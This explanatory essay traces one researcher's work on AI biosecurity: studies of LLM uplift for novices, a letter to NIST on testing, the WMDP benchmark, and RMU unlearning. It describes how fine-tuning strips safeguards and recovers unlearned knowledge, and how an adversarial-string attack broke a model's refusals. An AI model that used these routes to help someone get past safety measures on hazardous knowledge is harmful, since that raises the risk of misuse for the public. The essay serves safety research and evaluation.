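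Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, also found a large effect. The team, from the company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Novices with access to several LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the tests had scores from experts who had used only the internet, and the novices with LLMs outscored the experts on three of them. The LLMs alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the LLMs.

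Ho and Berg (2025) note in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* that written tests do not measure the hands-on skill that people gain only by practice, or the difficulty of getting access to a suitable laboratory. They call for trials in which people do physical laboratory work.

Early trials of this kind were tiny. In 2024 Anthropic tested eight people on basic laboratory tasks and saw no uplift from Claude, although both groups did surprisingly well. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a small protein. Those with an AI model did somewhat better than those with only the internet, but the difference was not statistically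 significant.

The strongest evidence comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models on laboratory tasks that resemble parts of virus research. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. This surprised many experts, who had predicted a larger effect, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

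If the groups were about equal in size, those percentages represent four people in one group and five in the other, which is too few to detect anything but a very large difference. Across the individual tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Models could therefore have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. The trial ran from June to August 2025, so it did not measure the effect of the much stronger models of late 2026.

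Models now help novices more than the internet does, at least with written work, which answers 1a3orn's first demand. The second remains unresolved because better plans have not yet led to clearly better results in the lab.

In the newer study by Zhang and colleagues, participants mainly used closed models, and 89.6% said they had little difficulty getting risky information despite the safeguards. If closed models provide risky information this easily, keeping weights private reduces risk less than Gopal and her co-authors assumed. Developers of closed models can still add safeguards later. Anthropic, for example, began filtering requests to Claude Opus 4 and the model's answers. A developer cannot enforce such filters on a copy running on someone else's computer.

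### How far open models trail closed ones

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested how dangerous altered copies could be. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes how the company fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model still scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk. OpenAI did this kind of testing, which Gopal and colleagues hoped insurance would encourage, without being liable for catastrophes.

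Passing such a test depends on how capable the model is, and open models are improving quickly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts them about four months behind closed ones on average. Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. These figures describe general ability, and the gap in biology could differ. Even so, open models have probably overtaken the closed models that Zhang and colleagues and Anthropic tested in 2025.

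A lag of three to six months would leave little time to react if a closed model turned out to give novices real help in the laboratory. Liability laws adopted only by Western countries would also not apply to Kimi's developer. There is no agreed point at which a developer should keep a model's weights private. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* states that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models.

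## Testing AI models for hazardous knowledge, advising NIST and the move to Anthropic

A letter to NIST dated 2 February 2024 comes closest to explaining why Gopal turned to AI. Writing for SecureBio, Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024) say that rapid progress in AI over the previous year had led the organisation to expand its technical team and study how people could misuse AI in biology. Ben Mueller of SecureBio later gave a slightly different account, published with Donoughe's *When AI outgrows our best scientists*. He said the programme began because AI companies wanted help understanding what their models could do in biology. Both accounts explain SecureBio's decision, and Gopal may have had other reasons.

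The letter responds to a request for information that NIST issued under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Esvelt signed first, Gopal second and Geetha Jeyapragasan, then a graduate student, last. SecureBio's *AI and Biotechnology Risks* lists the three in reverse order, so Jeyapragasan probably did most of the drafting.

### Four recommendations to NIST

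The first recommendation is that NIST's guidance on managing AI risks should cover biology, including biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data to design things like proteins. According to the letter, language models could tutor novices in practical skills that written protocols leave out, and design tools could help skilled attackers make something worse than any natural pathogen.

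The second is about how to test models. Multiple-choice questions are easy to run and show what a model knows. Open-ended questions show what it would tell a user, and a second model can mark the answers to save human labour. Practical tasks show what it can do. Esvelt and colleagues also want scores that reveal gradual improvement, such as the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the truth. Suppose a model raises its probability for the right answer from 5% to 40%, but still gives 45% to a wrong one. Its accuracy is zero both times, but the squared gap between its probability for the right answer and 100% falls from 0.90 to 0.36, so testers can see the model improving before it gets the question right.

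The third recommendation concerns red-teaming, in which people act as attackers. The letter calls for red-teamers with a wide range of skill, because novices may not know what to ask a model or notice when it is wrong. It also describes studies by RAND and OpenAI that compared people using a model with people using only the internet, but does not list such a comparison among the features NIST should ask for. That omission is odd, because critics had faulted the 2023 hackathon for lacking one.

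The fourth and most consequential recommendation, on standards, is that developers test every new model twice before release, once with its safeguards on and once after fine-tuning has removed them. For example, a model might score 20 with safeguards and 70 without them on a test where the danger threshold is 50. If the company keeps the weights private, the model stays below the threshold for as long as the safeguards hold, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards and get the model that scores 70. The letter suggests that standards might restrict the release of the weights in such a case.

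This turns the hackathon's design into a testing procedure. It also goes further than the hackathon paper's liability proposal, which left the decision to developers and their insurers. But the letter says only that standards "might" include such a restriction, and it does not specify a threshold. It also suggests that government agencies could host some risky models and check the identity of anyone who wants access.

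Gopal and her co-signatories also concede that "current models do not seem to significantly increase biological risk", citing the RAND and OpenAI studies. Three days earlier, SecureBio staff had told SoGive, an adviser to charity donors, that they did not think AI was yet likely to be a source of new pandemic risk, according to SoGive's *Call notes with SecureBio*. So the case for testing in early 2024 was about future models, as the case against open weights had been.

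Whether the concession still holds depends on the measure. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports uplift of 2.53-fold with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold with Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's 2025 trial of attack planning. But in the paper's own experiment, with 527 red teams, AI help fell below the study's threshold for concern overall, and biology was the least worrying area covered.

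### Writing questions about dangerous knowledge in public

The letter had suggested a multiple-choice benchmark specific to biosecurity. One appeared the next month, in March 2024, with Gopal as third author. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a publicly available set of four-choice questions. The current version has 3,668 questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The benchmark cost over $200,000 to develop.

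AI companies already tested for dangerous capabilities, but they kept the details private and covered only a few routes to harm. A good public list of questions about weapons could help someone build one, so the team wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms one part of it. They treated general biology as harmless and instructions for a weapon as off limits, and drew the questions from the specialist knowledge in between.

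Academics and consultants worked out how an attacker might proceed, then wrote questions on what that attacker would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team dropped any that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two more experts screened every biology and chemistry question for sensitive information, and lawyers helped check the set against US export controls.

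The biology questions focus on agents that spread from person to person, and the paper cites Esvelt's 2022 policy paper to support this priority. Topics include past weapons programmes, virology and the engineering of viruses. The team added nothing on releasing potential pandemic pathogens beyond what the historical questions include.

A common objection to this kind of test is that getting materials and equipment is the hard part of making a weapon. Li and colleagues reply that automation and outsourced laboratory work may make this easier, and that some knowledge helps people get around the obstacles. These are reasons to measure knowledge, but they do not show how much it matters compared with everything else an attacker needs. Li and colleagues also write that a model with a low score probably lacks knowledge an attacker would need, but that a high score does not show that a model is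 dangerous, because it may be unable to put the facts together into a plan.

To check whether the public questions were a good proxy for more dangerous ones, the team used 122 biology questions it had removed as too sensitive as a private test. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, was tested before and after the team tried to remove its hazardous knowledge, and both times its public and private scores were about the same as each other. That is encouraging, though with 122 questions the margin of error is about nine points either way, and both sets test recall.

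### What third place means

The paper has 57 authors. A footnote lists Nathaniel Li and Alexander Pan as first co-authors and Gopal, Summer Yue and Daniel Berrios as second co-authors. In machine learning, the order of names usually reflects the size of the contribution, so hers was probably among the largest. Yue and Berrios worked at Scale AI, while Gopal lists MIT and SecureBio as her affiliations and is the first author from either. Given her training, she more likely led or coordinated the work on biology questions than developed the machine learning method in the paper's second half. Helm-Burger, Justen and Esvelt, who had worked with her on the hackathon, are also authors.

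### How RMU makes a model forget

That second half is about unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. A user who finds a way around a model's refusals still can't get knowledge that the model no longer has.

The paper's method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, its activations. RMU scrambles these numbers for hazardous text and leaves them alone for harmless text:

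1. Make a frozen copy of the model for comparison, and choose one fairly early layer.
2. Pick a random direction **u**, a list of numbers with a total length of 1, and keep it fixed.
3. Feed the model hazardous text, and penalise it for the distance between its activations and a multiple of that direction, c × **u**. This is the forget loss.
4. Feed it harmless text, and penalise it for any drift from the frozen copy. This is the retain loss.
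5. Adjust the weights in the chosen layer and the two before it to reduce the total penalty, and repeat.

In symbols, with M for the activations of a token t at the chosen layer:

forget loss = average over hazardous tokens of ‖M_new(t) − c·**u**‖²

retain loss = average over harmless tokens of ‖M_new(t) − M_old(t)‖²

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

In a simplified model with only two activations per token, if **u** is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, the target is (6, 8). A hazardous token that starts at (1, 0) has a forget loss of 5² + 8² = 89. If training moves it to (5, 7), the loss falls to 2. A harmless token that drifts from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1) has a retain loss of only 0.01, but this is multiplied by α, which the team set to 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, so it adds 12 to the total loss. The model therefore learns to change its activations on hazardous text while keeping those on other text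 nearly the same.

An earlier version of the method, called CUT, tried to steer the model towards the activations of a novice. Further experiments showed that CUT worked because it made the activations larger, which seems to leave the later layers unable to process them. The direction did not matter, and RMU works just as well with a random one.

The hazardous text consisted of biology papers, including those used to write the questions, and passages about hacking from the code-sharing site GitHub. The harmless text came from Wikipedia. The team did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage to a model's general abilities.

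### Scores before and after

The team measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 school, university and professional subjects. Guessing scores 25% on all three tests below.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

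Scores on hazardous knowledge fall close to chance, and scores on general knowledge drop by two points at most. SCRUB, the best of three older methods on biology, only lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score to 43.8%, and the model's MMLU score fell by almost seven points.

RMU lowered Yi-34B's scores in some MMLU subjects much more than its average score. Its virology score fell from 57.2% to 22.3%, and its computer security score from 84.0% to 46.0%. The questions in these subjects are introductory ones that a medical student or a network administrator might ask. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU removes too much. They propose giving the original model to approved users, such as virologists, and the altered one to everybody else, which would require the developer to verify who the approved users are.

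### Whether the knowledge is really gone

The team tried several ways to recover the knowledge. They trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the altered models' activations, but these did only slightly better than guessing. They also tried an automated attack, on just two questions, that searches for strings of characters that make a model comply. It broke the original Yi-34B's refusals in under 50 steps, but the altered model still produced gibberish after 2,500.

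Fine-tuning was much more effective. When the team retrained an altered Mistral-7B on the hacking texts, its cybersecurity score recovered. They did not report the same experiment for biology, but nothing about the method suggests that biological knowledge would be harder to recover. They suspect that RMU hides knowledge more than it removes it, since it changes only three layers. Later research has also mostly found that dangerous knowledge is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to remove once a model has learned it.

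RMU is therefore a poor answer to the problem Gopal raised in 2023. It can help a company that keeps its weights private, because the company can apply it just before offering the model to customers. But anyone who downloads an altered model can fine-tune it. Under the testing procedure in the NIST letter, such a model could pass the first test and fail the second.

### How researchers use WMDP in 2026

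WMDP soon had little room left as a measure of how dangerous the best models are. GPT-4 scored 82.2% on the biology questions in the 2024 paper, and models have improved enormously since. Its main use now is to compare unlearning methods, often on the same small model that the original team used. *UnlearningSoup* (2026), for example, still tests on Zephyr-7B. It combines the biology and cybersecurity scores into one:

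combined score = √((biology² + cybersecurity²) ÷ 2)

By this formula, RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 54.7 to 29.7. Other researchers have since studied related problems. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) uses WMDP to study whether unlearning survives a longer conversation. *ICCU* (2026) uses refusal rules to stop a model from disclosing hazardous knowledge, which is a weaker aim than removing it. A low WMDP score could mean that the knowledge is gone or only that the model doesn't disclose it.

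*SHRED* (2026) reports a more basic flaw. WMDP comes with a collection of hazardous texts for models to unlearn, on the assumption that the answers to its questions come from those texts. *SHRED* searches the texts for distinctive words from each correct answer and finds at least one for 92.9% of biology questions but only 46.1% of cybersecurity questions. Many of the matches are coincidences, so the true overlap is smaller. A method could make a model unlearn everything in the texts and still leave it able to answer many of the questions. The problem is probably smaller for biology, since its texts include the papers that the question writers used.

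### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's next major test was the 2025 Virology Capabilities Test, the laboratory troubleshooting test on which Claude models overtook expert virologists. SecureBio credits it to "Götting et al.", and Mueller writes that the virologist Jasper Götting joined in spring 2024 to co-lead it. Neither mentions Gopal in connection with the test. She could have contributed to its early planning, but there is no evidence that she did.

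SecureBio has since built the other kinds of test that the NIST letter recommended. One of them, ABC-Bench, tests AI agents on technical steps toward assembling viral DNA. Biologists with doctorates averaged 24%, and Mueller reports that leading models matched or beat them. In a laboratory, a robot following a model's protocol assembled DNA. Seth Donoughe, who led the AI group until 2026, describes a problem that the letter did not anticipate. Experts write the questions and check the answers, so they can no longer write a useful test once models know more than they do. Donoughe suggests asking models to predict the results of new experiments, then checking the predictions against the actual results.

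### Gopal's role in SecureBio's AI work

According to a third-party wiki that cites SecureBio's team page, Gopal co-led the organisation's AI project. This is consistent with her co-authorship of the WMDP paper and her signature on the NIST letter, but other accounts of the programme do not confirm it. In January 2024, SecureBio told SoGive that its AI work cost $700,000 every six months, which paid for a team lead, a policy scientist, a research assistant and outside contractors, among others, but the notes do not include their names. Mueller's history starts with meeting Donoughe in February 2024 and does not mention Gopal, although the letter and the benchmark date from the same weeks. The history was written as a farewell to Donoughe, so the omission is weak evidence about Gopal's role.

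### The evidence that she joined Anthropic

According to the same wiki, Gopal later joined Anthropic's technical staff. The best supporting evidence is a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog from 19 August 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* by Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), which lists Gopal as the sixth of eleven authors. This makes the move very likely, although outside collaborators sometimes write for company blogs too. The post also shows that she had begun working with Anthropic's researchers by then, but it doesn't give her start date or job title. GCSP's undated profile still places her at MIT, but it may be old.

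The post is about removing dangerous information before a model learns it. Chen and colleagues used a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, to find harmful material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in the training data. They then trained new models from scratch on what was left. On a test of harmful capabilities, filtering cut the models' margin over random guessing by 33%, and the models kept their useful abilities. For instance, if guessing scores 25% and an unfiltered model scores 40%, a filtered one would score about 35%. RMU achieved a much larger drop on WMDP, but the two results come from different models and tests.

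Soice and colleagues proposed this kind of filtering in 2023, and it may suit open-weight models better than unlearning does. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* argues that methods that suppress knowledge after training are plausible only when users reach a model through its developer's service, and that filtering the training data builds in safeguards that are harder to tamper with. The earlier WMDP paper, however, warned that attackers could use fine-tuning to put filtered information back.

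Gopal's name on the post shows that she worked on this research, but not that she had any part in Anthropic's decisions about which models to release or what safeguards to give them.
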